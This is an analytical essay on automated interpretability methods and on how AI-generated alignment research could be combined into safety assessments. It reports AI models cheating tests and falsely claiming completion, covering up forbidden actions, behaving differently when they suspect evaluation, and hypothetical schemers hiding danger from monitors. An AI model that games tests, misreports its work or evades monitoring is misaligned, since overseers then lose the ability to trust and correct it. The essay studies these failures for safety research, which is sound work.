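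Retesting works less well for faults that are rare, or that a model shows only when it doesn't suspect a test. In the experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made a model more likely to say it was being tested. That was sensible, but a model could recognise a test without saying so. A method that taught the model to behave well only during tests could then pass every benchmark and audit in the study, and rerunning them would not expose it.

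## Machine-made explanations of what happens inside neural networks

A model's internal activity might reveal that it represents its situation as a likely test, even when its behaviour doesn't. Interpretability research tries to work out what that activity means. A large language model contains millions of neurons, each of which computes a single number, its activation, from the activations in earlier layers. Researchers can record every activation and change any of them, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but the activations aren't labelled with what they represent.

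Mechanistic interpretability aims to describe the algorithm a network runs and locate each step in the network. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues did this by hand for one small skill of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang's team traced this skill to 26 attention heads, components that move information between words. A part of a network that carries out one such task is called a circuit. People could never cover a large model by hand, so researchers have begun to automate the work.

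### From activations to a label and a score

Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the labelling of single neurons in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). Their method has three steps:

1. Show GPT-4 some passages that activate the neuron strongly, with each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and ask what the neuron responds to.
2. Give GPT-4 only the label and have it predict the neuron's activations on other passages.
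3. Score the label by the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Suppose a neuron fires on "dollars", "pounds" and "euros" in the first set of passages, and GPT-4 labels it "money". A rival label would be "a unit after a number". The table compares the two labels' predictions on ten new words.

| Word in context | Actual | "Money" | "Unit after a number" |
|---|---|---|---|
| paid forty **dollars** | 9 | 9 | 9 |
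| owed six **pounds** | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| cost ninety **euros** | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| five unrelated words | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lost ten **kilos** | 8 | 0 | 9 |
| the **euro** fell | 1 | 9 | 0 |

Both labels score 0.99 on the first eight words. Adding the last two lowers the score for "money" to 0.65 and leaves the other at 0.99. If the test passages had never mentioned kilos or a falling euro, the wrong label would have kept its score of 0.99.

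Bills and colleagues applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, who started the project, estimates that about 1.7% of neurons are interpretable by its most generous measure.

Even good scores overstated how well the labels explained the neurons. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Jing Huang and colleagues first checked whether neurons fired on everything that fitted their labels and on nothing else. A neuron can respond to money, for example, without the rest of the model making much use of its response, so they also tested whether changing each neuron changed how the model handled the concept in its label. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little or no causal effect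 on how the model handled those concepts.

Part of the problem may have been that researchers were labelling neurons. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and one in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading theory, superposition, was that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have more concepts than neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second network, often a sparse autoencoder, to separate the first network's activity into a larger set of features, and labelled those instead.

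Cammarata now argues that the theory was wrong and that the tools were poor. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* appeared to have unrelated jobs, but it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The labelling tool missed this because it used only earlier words. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model, suggest that about 90% of its neurons have one main job in each direction of activation. This figure isn't comparable with the 1.7%, because it depends on what counts as one job and which activations the auditor ignores as too weak. The essay also comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company, and is presented as a working hypothesis. But a second Goodfire post offers some related evidence. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), it reports automated explanations that predict when neurons will fire.

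Machines have also taken over some of the experiments. Arthur Conmy and colleagues (2023) wrote a program, ACDC, that removes a network's connections one at a time and keeps those that matter for a chosen behaviour. GPT-2 small can complete "The war lasted from 1732 to 17" with a plausible later year. For this skill, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, all of which people had already found by hand. In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent that forms hypotheses about neurons in image models and tests them by generating and editing pictures. If a neuron fires on pictures of dogs in parks, for example, MAIA can remove the dog and check whether the neuron still fires. By late 2026, Cammarata was describing agents that test large numbers of explanations of neurons and circuits.

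### Testing an explanation by changing the network

An agent that proposes thousands of circuits needs an automatic way to reject the bad ones. The usual test, which applies Woodward's idea of intervention, is to change an internal state and check whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this test, partly to stop researchers from telling "just-so" stories unrelated to how a model works.

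Suppose a network adds three numbers, and an agent proposes that the network first adds the first two and stores their sum in a particular group of neurons. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 4 + 5 + 9, copies the group's activations, and inserts them while the network processes 1 + 2 + 3. If the agent is right, 9 has replaced the stored 3, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted output.

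Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests an explanation by swapping activations in ways that should not change the output if the explanation is correct. During 1 + 2 + 3, the researcher could replace the group's activations with those from 0 + 3 + 8, whose first two numbers also add up to 3. Anything the explanation leaves out gets activations from randomly chosen sums. The network should still output 6, and if its accuracy falls, the explanation is missing something. An explanation that lists the whole network would pass, because it leaves nothing out to scramble. A good score therefore means little unless the explanation is also much simpler than the network.

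### Thousands of explanations for one tiny network

A harder problem is that many incompatible explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network small enough to search thoroughly. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute this is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A".

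Researchers first tested every possible circuit in a network by deleting the rest of it, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. Then they looked for ways to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. On average, 535.8 readings per circuit were consistent with its activations, or 45,543 in total. Next they took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

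The problem got worse with more neurons. When Méloux and colleagues increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network to compute up to four logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

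The totals probably exaggerate the disagreement, since a circuit and the same circuit with a useless extra neuron count as two. XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few ways to tell explanations apart. Méloux and colleagues tried to show that the problem persists in larger networks, using one that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They found 3,209 valid circuits in its final layers. But they had designed those layers with only three neurons each, so they were again searching a tiny network, this time one that took its input from a larger network. Nobody can run the full search on a language model, and it is unclear how many explanations one would have.

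Someone who only wants to predict or control a network might not care if more than one explanation of it survives testing. Physicists, for example, use both Lagrange's and Hamilton's formulations of classical mechanics, which make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and it seems right as long as the surviving explanations agree about the effects of everything a developer might do to the network, but they may not.

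A worked example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how two explanations can fit the same network equally well. The network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two neurons, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Deleting either neuron leaves the output correct, so the remaining one looks like the circuit. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. If an output of 1 means "tell a lie", a developer who accepts that A is the circuit and removes it will find that the model lies exactly as before. In larger networks, researchers have seen other components compensate in this way for a deleted one, and call it the hydra effect.

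If X is set to 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, whereas the explanation that B alone is the circuit predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the explanation that only A matters, which leaves only the explanation that includes both neurons. More varied interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between the competing explanations. Until someone finds them, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of whichever one the method happened to return. An agent could help by searching for interventions for which its surviving explanations predict different outputs.

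### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

That paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found apparent brain activity because it tested a very large number of points in the scan without correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent of the dead salmon in interpretability is an untrained network with random weights. If a method finds a mechanism there, its findings in trained networks are suspect too.

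Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) applied this to the labelling method. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from trained and random language models, then had a machine label and score the features. The two kinds of model got similar scores. This can happen because a random network still turns different words into different numbers, so a feature can correctly carry the label "the word *euro*" in a network that has learned nothing about money. The score measures whether the label fits the feature, not whether training produced anything worth explaining.

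Probes have the same weakness. A probe is a small program that reads one property from a network's activations, as the invented lie detector does. The inductive bias probe, despite its name, works by retraining the network. The salmon paper describes probes that predicted whether film reviews were favourable from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing. But when the researchers trained the same kind of probe on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, the results for the real model were not statistically distinguishable from those for the copies at any layer, although the later layers came closer to a distinguishable difference.

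A second experiment used probes to predict the latitude and longitude of place names from the activations of a small model, Pythia-160M. Probes on the first layer, which only converts tokens to numbers, already reached an R² of about 0.45. With all the later layers scrambled, the R² at the end of the network was still about 0.38. The real model's final layers did clearly better, so the later layers do refine the geographic information. But a researcher who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited the later layers with information that was mostly present in the first.

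The paper's remedy is to run every method on randomised copies and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 5%. The check doesn't require training a new model, so it is practical even for large ones. It should suit automated research particularly well, since an agent can run it on every finding. But it is a weak test, because it shows only that a finding depends on what the network learned. Both one-neuron explanations in the lying example would pass it.

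### When the map does the computing

To test whether a network carries out an algorithm, researchers need a map from its activations to the steps of the algorithm. If the algorithm adds three numbers, for example, the map identifies which activations mean "the first two numbers add up to 9". Most researchers allow only linear maps, which are built from weighted sums. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that without this restriction, and under reasonable assumptions, any network can be mapped perfectly onto any algorithm.

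A flexible enough map can compute the answer itself, even if the network doesn't. If a network's activations are different for every question, the map could work like a lookup table that lists, for each pattern, whether the answer is a lie. It would identify every lie even if the network never represented the difference between lying and telling the truth. It could also pass the swap test by looking up a pattern that leads to the output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues found that, with flexible maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the task with Mary and John, which those models can't do at all.

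Going back to linear maps avoids the absurd result, but only by assuming that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because without the assumption nobody has a principled way to decide how complicated a map may be. The assumption is a small theory about neural networks, and researchers can test it, for instance by measuring how much of a network's behaviour the best linear explanation fails to predict. They can also test a map on a random, untrained copy of the network. If the map scores as well there as on the trained network, the map is probably doing the computing.

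### Grading explanations and defining them

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually choose between them using qualities such as simplicity. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi propose a way to grade explanations on such qualities, which they draw from four traditions in the philosophy of science. Bayesians look for accuracy and simplicity, followers of Thomas Kuhn for scope and fruitfulness, followers of David Deutsch for explanations that are hard to vary, and those in the fourth tradition for general laws.

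Such grades can distinguish between explanations that have the same score. A third label for the invented neuron might be "dollars, pounds, euros and kilos, except when the euro falls". It fits all ten words, but anyone could add another exception, and it doesn't predict whether litres will activate the neuron. "A unit after a number" fits just as well and implies that they will. The salmon paper accepts such virtues as legitimate grounds for choosing an explanation, but points out that they can't be used to decide between A and B in the lying example.

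Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs are especially promising. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) developed these using small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. You can prove how accurate such a network is by running it on every input, but that proof is long and requires no insight. A shorter proof has to use some fact about how the network works, so its length is a rough measure of understanding. Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks and found that shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding, and that more faithful understanding gave tighter guarantees of accuracy. The main obstacle was noise, because a proof has to allow for the worst case of every small, unexplained irregularity in the weights, and these worst cases add up.

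The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, tries to avoid this obstacle by seeking explanations that need not be proofs. In *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022), Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu propose treating quantities as unrelated until someone gives an argument that they are related. An explanation is then a set of arguments that a program can use to estimate how often a network will do something before observing it.

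Suppose a model produces a dangerous output only when two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one input in 10,000. If the signals are independent, both will be on for one input in 100 million, and a million random tests would have a 99% chance of missing the dangerous output. If someone then shows that both signals respond to the same rare word, the estimate rises to as much as one in 10,000. Researchers can learn this without seeing the dangerous output, which is an advantage over testing.

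Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) turns the hope that such explanations exist into a precise conjecture. It concerns circuits of reversible logic gates, such as one that turns each string of 30 bits into another. About a million of these strings end in ten zeros, and a random circuit would turn roughly 1,000 of those into strings that also end in ten zeros. A circuit that turned none of them into such strings would be a very unlikely coincidence unless something in its structure prevented it. The conjecture is that every circuit with this property, whatever its size, has a short explanation that a fast program can check, and that for nearly all random circuits the program would reject any proposed explanation.

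People wouldn't need to understand these explanations, so the approach could in principle keep up with superhuman systems. But the estimate depends on which arguments the program receives. An agent that wanted to hide the danger could leave out the argument about the rare word, and the program would still treat the signals as independent. Somebody would have to search for missing arguments, much as reviewers of a formal safety proof search for missing harms.

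### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full account of how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it had moved towards work likely to help with AI safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that its leaders had found a full account difficult to obtain. Lindsey (2026) also gives more urgent reasons in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

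Reading what models write is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators of these incidents want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, and they can't wait for a general theory. The team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's future behaviour, which is closer to the theory of generalization that Pachocki says is missing.

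Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe giving up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Cammarata, by contrast, concludes from the recent evidence that the outlook for understanding whole networks is far better than researchers had feared.

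Anthropic now favours tools that translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to describe an activation pattern in words, and the other learns to rebuild the pattern from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. AI agents investigating deliberately misaligned models did better with the method than without it, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had made the models misaligned.

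Unlike circuits, these descriptions may indicate that the model suspects a test without explaining what caused the suspicion or what would remove it. They could also be wrong, because training rewards text that is useful to the second copy, whether or not it is true or readable. The two copies might come to use phrases that mean something different to a human reader. If the original model were scheming, its copy's descriptions might also be unreliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies by other means, such as changing the prompt. Anthropic now runs monitors based on similar tools on models in use, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

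Judging a tool by whether it helps avoids some of the arguments about what counts as an explanation. But the salmon paper warns that even a test of usefulness can mislead without a control. Agents given a page of suggestive text might investigate more thoroughly regardless of its content. One could test this by giving some agents descriptions of the wrong activations and seeing whether they do just as well.

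## From many AI-generated findings to one safety assessment

Before a developer releases a new model, somebody has to combine benchmark scores, audits and readings of the model's activations into one judgement about whether it is safe. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, call this an overall safety assessment. They define it as an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not scheming. They argue that AI agents could produce an assessment that looks compelling but is catastrophically wrong, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

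### Evidence that nobody can mark

In the plan they examine, people first confirm that today's agents aren't scheming. Those agents gather evidence about a slightly more capable successor, which helps assess its successor, and so on up to superintelligence. Small risks add up over such a chain. If each assessment had an independent 2% chance of letting through a system that schemes, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten generations would be about 18%.

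The estimates also have to be calibrated, so that about one in a hundred systems given a 1% risk of scheming is in fact scheming. Weather forecasters can check their calibration against thousands of days, but developers release too few models to do the same, and might learn of a mistake only when it was too late to correct.

The evidence for such an estimate comes from alignment proxies. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists the ones the company uses: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits. It acknowledges that each has limitations. Someone then has to judge how much a good result on a proxy reveals about alignment, and Bowkis and colleagues think people are bad at this.

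They use Jan Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem, has a clear criterion of success. A fuzzy task doesn't, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it contain one. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, people tend to make the same mistakes, so asking more of them doesn't help much.

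Their historical example is the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves must travel through. An experiment in 1887 failed to detect it, and Einstein's 1905 theory made it unnecessary. Physicists were wrong for decades, but they eventually corrected the mistake because they could keep testing. Alignment researchers may not have that chance because, as Carlsmith also warns, a flawed assessment may leave no second attempt. A company also can't simply train agents on human ratings of their assessments, because the agents would learn the raters' mistakes too.

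### Why an agent's errors may be harder to spot

Human research contains undetected errors too, as Bowkis and colleagues accept. They give five reasons to expect worse from agents.

One is optimisation pressure. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the errors that survive are the ones people miss. Suppose an agent's papers contain ten obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and ten subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training removes errors in proportion to how often reviewers catch them, one obvious error and nine subtle ones remain. Reviewers used to catch half of the errors and now catch 18%. The papers have improved, because reviewers miss about eight errors instead of ten, but a clean review has become much weaker evidence that a paper is correct. Things would be worse if training also taught agents to make their errors more persuasive.

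Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that tests a model for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Renaming the file is easy once somebody notices. But models can recognise who wrote a text from slight clues, so an agent might leak the same information in ways that a human reviewer wouldn't check.

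Agents can write far more papers than people can read carefully, and reviewers under pressure will miss more mistakes. Some papers may also rest on arguments that people can't follow at all, for example because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or rules of thumb that a model learned from vast amounts of data. Copies of one model also share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

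These reasons are sensible, but they aren't measurements. The current errors that Bowkis and colleagues cite are mostly crude. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. People can catch errors like these fairly easily. It is still an open empirical question whether subtler errors get past reviewers more often when an agent makes them than when a person does.

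*Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a short post about a longer paper, suggests giving safety researchers faulty AI output without warning to see whether they notice. Suppose a company plants 20 flaws in a set of papers, and reviewers find 14 of them (70%) and seven flaws that nobody planted. If both kinds are equally easy to spot, the papers had about ten natural flaws, and about three remain. Optimisation pressure is a reason to think natural flaws are harder to spot, which would make three a minimum. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* concedes that the proposed study mostly doesn't work in its current form, but a similar one seems well worth running.

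### Ten papers and one assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose agents write ten papers about a new system, each testing for a different sign of safety. Each sign has a 90% chance of appearing if the system is safe and a 30% chance if it is scheming. Before reading the papers, the developer thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, and the papers then report that all ten signs appeared.

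If the papers are independent, each one multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.3/0.9, or one third. After ten papers the odds are 1 to 59,049, so the chance of scheming is 0.0017%.

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the persona selection model, roughly the idea that training picks out one of the many characters a language model has learned to imitate. Say there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false, and that in this case each sign appears 90% of the time whether or not the system is scheming. Then

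probability of ten signs if scheming = 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰

probability of ten signs if safe = 0.9¹⁰

The first is almost exactly a tenth of the second, so the chance of scheming is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, which is more than 5,000 times the earlier figure.

| Papers, all favourable | Chance of scheming if independent | Chance of scheming with the shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 29% |
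| 2 | 10% | 17% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| 10 | 0.0017% | 9.1% |
| 100 | effectively zero | 9.1% |

After the first five papers, further ones of the same kind add almost nothing. Varying the assumptions would help far more. If five papers relied on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption independently had a 10% chance of being false, the chance of scheming would fall to about 1%. The unanimous result should also make the developer more suspicious of the shared assumption. Ten favourable results are about twice as likely if that assumption is false and the tests can't distinguish safe systems from scheming ones, so the chance that it is false rises from 10% to 18%.

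All this is easy to calculate once somebody has identified the assumption and assigned it a probability. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes do so with a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which claims depend on which others. But the diagram omits assumptions nobody has thought of, and comparing papers two at a time may not reveal them. Suppose three papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong, and any two are wrong together 1% of the time, as they would be if they were independent. If all three were independent, they would all be wrong 0.1% of the time. But if the third is wrong whenever the other two are, all three are wrong 1% of the time, even though every pair still looks independent.

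The dependencies can also change from one model to the next. Many papers might reasonably ignore gradient hacking, in which a model deliberately influences its own training, because no current model can do it. If the next model can, the conclusions of all those papers fail together.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a step of this kind. It claims that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four arguments support this claim, based on earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the training that these models received, and Anthropic's alignment assessment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is legitimate as long as they wouldn't all fail for the same reason. A tendency to behave well in tests could undermine the alignment assessment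 and, if earlier models had the same tendency, the argument from experience with them too. The report lists among its limitations the possibility that test awareness is more common than Anthropic believes.

The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, but Claude may share blind spots with the models being assessed. Outside reviewers can partly compensate for this. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only the report as evidence, and Anthropic could have vetoed their review, though it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

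### Models that suspect a test

Much safety research assumes that a model behaves in a test as it would in use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested does no harm if the model acts the same way regardless, but there are signs that it often doesn't. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses audits in which Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for this effect. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the tools linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour.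 Without one, readers can't correct the audit results for the effect, or even tell whether the results are too favourable or too harsh.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat, and it did so in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

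*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, reports a bias in the other direction. All six models studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

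The two results may be compatible, because the line that peralice added also hinted at what the benchmark was for. The fall in cheating from 34% to 7% therefore fits two explanations. Fable may have cheated less because it thought it was being watched, or because it had been unsure whether the shortcut was allowed and the line made clear that it wasn't. The first explanation implies that Fable will cheat more when it thinks nobody is watching, while the second implies that clearer instructions would fix the problem.

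Some alignment researchers conclude from problems like this that conceptual work has to come first, because an experiment can't measure scheming or honesty until somebody has worked out what would count as either. Experiments are useful too, though Carlsmith notes that some people consider conceptual research basically the only kind that matters. Another experiment could separate the two explanations of Fable's behaviour, for example by telling the model that the shortcut is forbidden but that nobody will read the transcript. But the experimenter has to think of both explanations first, and an agent that only had to report the change in the cheating rate would have no reason to.

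Developers can't necessarily fall back on monitoring what models do and write either. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues find in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. Tests and monitoring could therefore become less reliable at the same time.

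### Whether to hand the research over

Human researchers have these faults too. They share textbooks, methods and fashions, overlook their friends' mistakes, and have to combine papers that depend on each other. Agents also have some advantages. In both of Anthropic's experiments with automated researchers, for instance, the failed attempts were recorded, which rarely happens in human research. A developer could also put the same question to models from rival companies, although those models aren't fully independent because they were trained on much of the same text.

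This reply shows that automated research might be no worse than human research, but not that a safety assessment based on it is reliable. An error rate that was tolerable when people wrote a few papers about weak models may not be tolerable when assessing a superintelligence, whether people or AIs write the papers.

A related objection is that alignment research has more feedback than Bowkis and colleagues allow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Misbehavior that wasn't catastrophic therefore changed a risk assessment. People can keep learning this way as long as small failures come before large ones. That is likely when the failures come from honest mistakes or bad habits, but much less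 likely with a scheming system, which would have a strong reason to avoid small failures that could expose it.

Another proposal is to automate only the crisp tasks for now, such as writing code and running experiments, and leave the judgement to people. Developers already do something like this, and it avoids the worst of the problem. But tasks that look crisp contain many small judgements. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and which results to report. Whoever later judges the evidence will inherit those decisions, often without knowing the agent made them. People would also have to assess a rapidly growing number of results. At some point they will be tempted to let agents invent the measures of alignment as well, and a flaw in one measure would affect every study that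 used it.

Carlsmith makes the fullest case for trying anyway. He builds it around a safe AI researcher as good as the best human experts, which Leike in 2022 called a "minimum viable product" for alignment. He argues that if people could solve the problem alone, they could solve it faster with such a system. Even if they could never solve the whole problem alone, they might still be able to build the system. They could also keep checking its work and step in when they find a fault, rather than handing everything over.

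Carlsmith answers much of the objection about fuzzy tasks with his order of events. Agents would first automate experimental work, where people judge results relatively well. They would then run huge numbers of experiments on methods for judging conceptual work, and people would rely on them for conceptual work only after that. He also expects companies to spend heavily on evaluating fuzzy work because they need it for business plans and drug research, though he worries that the solutions may arrive too late.

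He agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that the final step, making a safety case, is partly conceptual for even the first such system, because somebody has to combine different kinds of evidence into one accurate estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that this won't take major conceptual advances. They think there has been minimal progress on training agents for such tasks, despite considerable effort, but most of their paper's research agenda is meant to make automation work. In practice, he and they disagree about how much anyone should rely on an assessment before that research succeeds.

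Agents are also more useful for finding danger than for establishing safety. If an agent discovers a prompt that makes a model sabotage its overseers, people can check the finding by running the prompt. They don't need a theory of how the evidence fits together, and it doesn't matter how many of the agent's other ideas were wrong. Carlsmith counts such evidence as a benefit even if automated research never solves alignment. A company could reasonably accept an agent's evidence of danger well before it accepted the agent's conclusion that a model is safe.

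### Training on problems with known answers

One way to teach agents fuzzy judgement is to train them on a related task that people can mark, and hope that the skill carries over. Bowkis and colleagues consider training an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it becomes good at designing new ones. The two tasks seem close because both require knowing what drives a model's behaviour, but the agent can learn only as much as it can get from the existing tests. In the lie detector example, it would get full marks for predicting the 99% on the held-out questions without noticing the word "pretend".

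Finished research projects offer better practice. Researchers could give a team's early notes and code to an agent whose training data ended before the project did, have it try to continue the work, and compare its conclusions with the team's. Carlsmith suggests a similar test of human oversight, in which physicists who don't know string theory try to reproduce recent results in the field with help from an AI system that hasn't seen those results. In philosophy, where few answers are known, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in good arguments and test whether AI helps people find them.

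These tests are practical and would reveal a lot about which methods help. But they are biased toward problems that people managed to solve and agree on, because only those have known answers. Alignment is a young field and has few such problems. To know whether success on them carries over to judging a superintelligence, developers would need either a theory of generalization or some other way to check the harder judgements.

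### Debate and decomposition

Decomposition, or splitting a hard judgement into smaller ones, lets small errors accumulate. Someone with an independent 95% chance of judging each step correctly has only a 36% chance of getting all the steps of a 20-step argument right.

Debate reduces the human judge's work, because the AI system attacking an argument picks the step it rates weakest and the judge needs to rule only on that step. If attacking a bad step is easier than defending it, honest arguments should usually win, even when the judge couldn't have assessed the whole argument.

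One of the two obstacles Bowkis and colleagues see is that some of the small questions will still be fuzzy. For example, an agent might deliberately train a small model to scheme and show that a certain method detects the scheming. A judge would then have to decide how much this reveals about a much larger model that nobody trained to scheme, and experts disagree about questions like that. Decomposition still helps if the small questions are easier than the original, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

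The other obstacle is combining the answers. Debate suits deductive arguments, where the conclusion follows if every step is right, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. A judge could correctly approve all ten papers in the earlier example, then wrongly arrive at 0.0017% by multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent.

Debate may handle this better than the objection suggests. The opposing system could point out that all ten papers assume the persona selection model, and a judge could check that by reading them. The debaters could then argue about how likely that assumption is to be false. This works only if one of them notices the assumption. Two copies of the same model might both take it for granted, so it would make sense to use debaters from different developers and to reward the opposing system for finding assumptions that the papers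 share.

### Compressing a body of research

If people can't read thousands of papers, they might read a few that contain most of what the others found. Bowkis and colleagues propose a method they call compactification, in which an agent writes a small number of new research outputs to stand in for the whole collection. A second agent sees only these outputs and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and the first agent's score depends on how well the second one does. This is more ambitious than having an agent select the most important papers, which would leave readers dependent on its selection.

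The score is appealing because it favors something like unification. A few general claims can imply many results, while a list of unrelated correlations is hard to compress. This leaves people with a manageable amount of work to check. Having fewer pieces of evidence also means fewer dependencies between them to get wrong.

But a summary can score well by agreeing with the papers even where they are wrong. If all ten rest on a false assumption, a summary that states the assumption will predict their conclusions very well. Similarly, a short formula reproduced Ptolemy's table of refraction but was wrong about how light bends. A summary might also leave out the one odd result that should have caused concern, because a single exception hardly affects the average score.

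Developers could fix part of this by scoring each summary on experiments that nobody has run yet, and by giving extra weight to results that conflict with the rest. The new experiments should include some in which the shared assumption affects the prediction. For the ten papers, developers might train a model in a way that shouldn't pick out any of the characters it has learned to imitate, and ask the second agent to predict how the model will behave.
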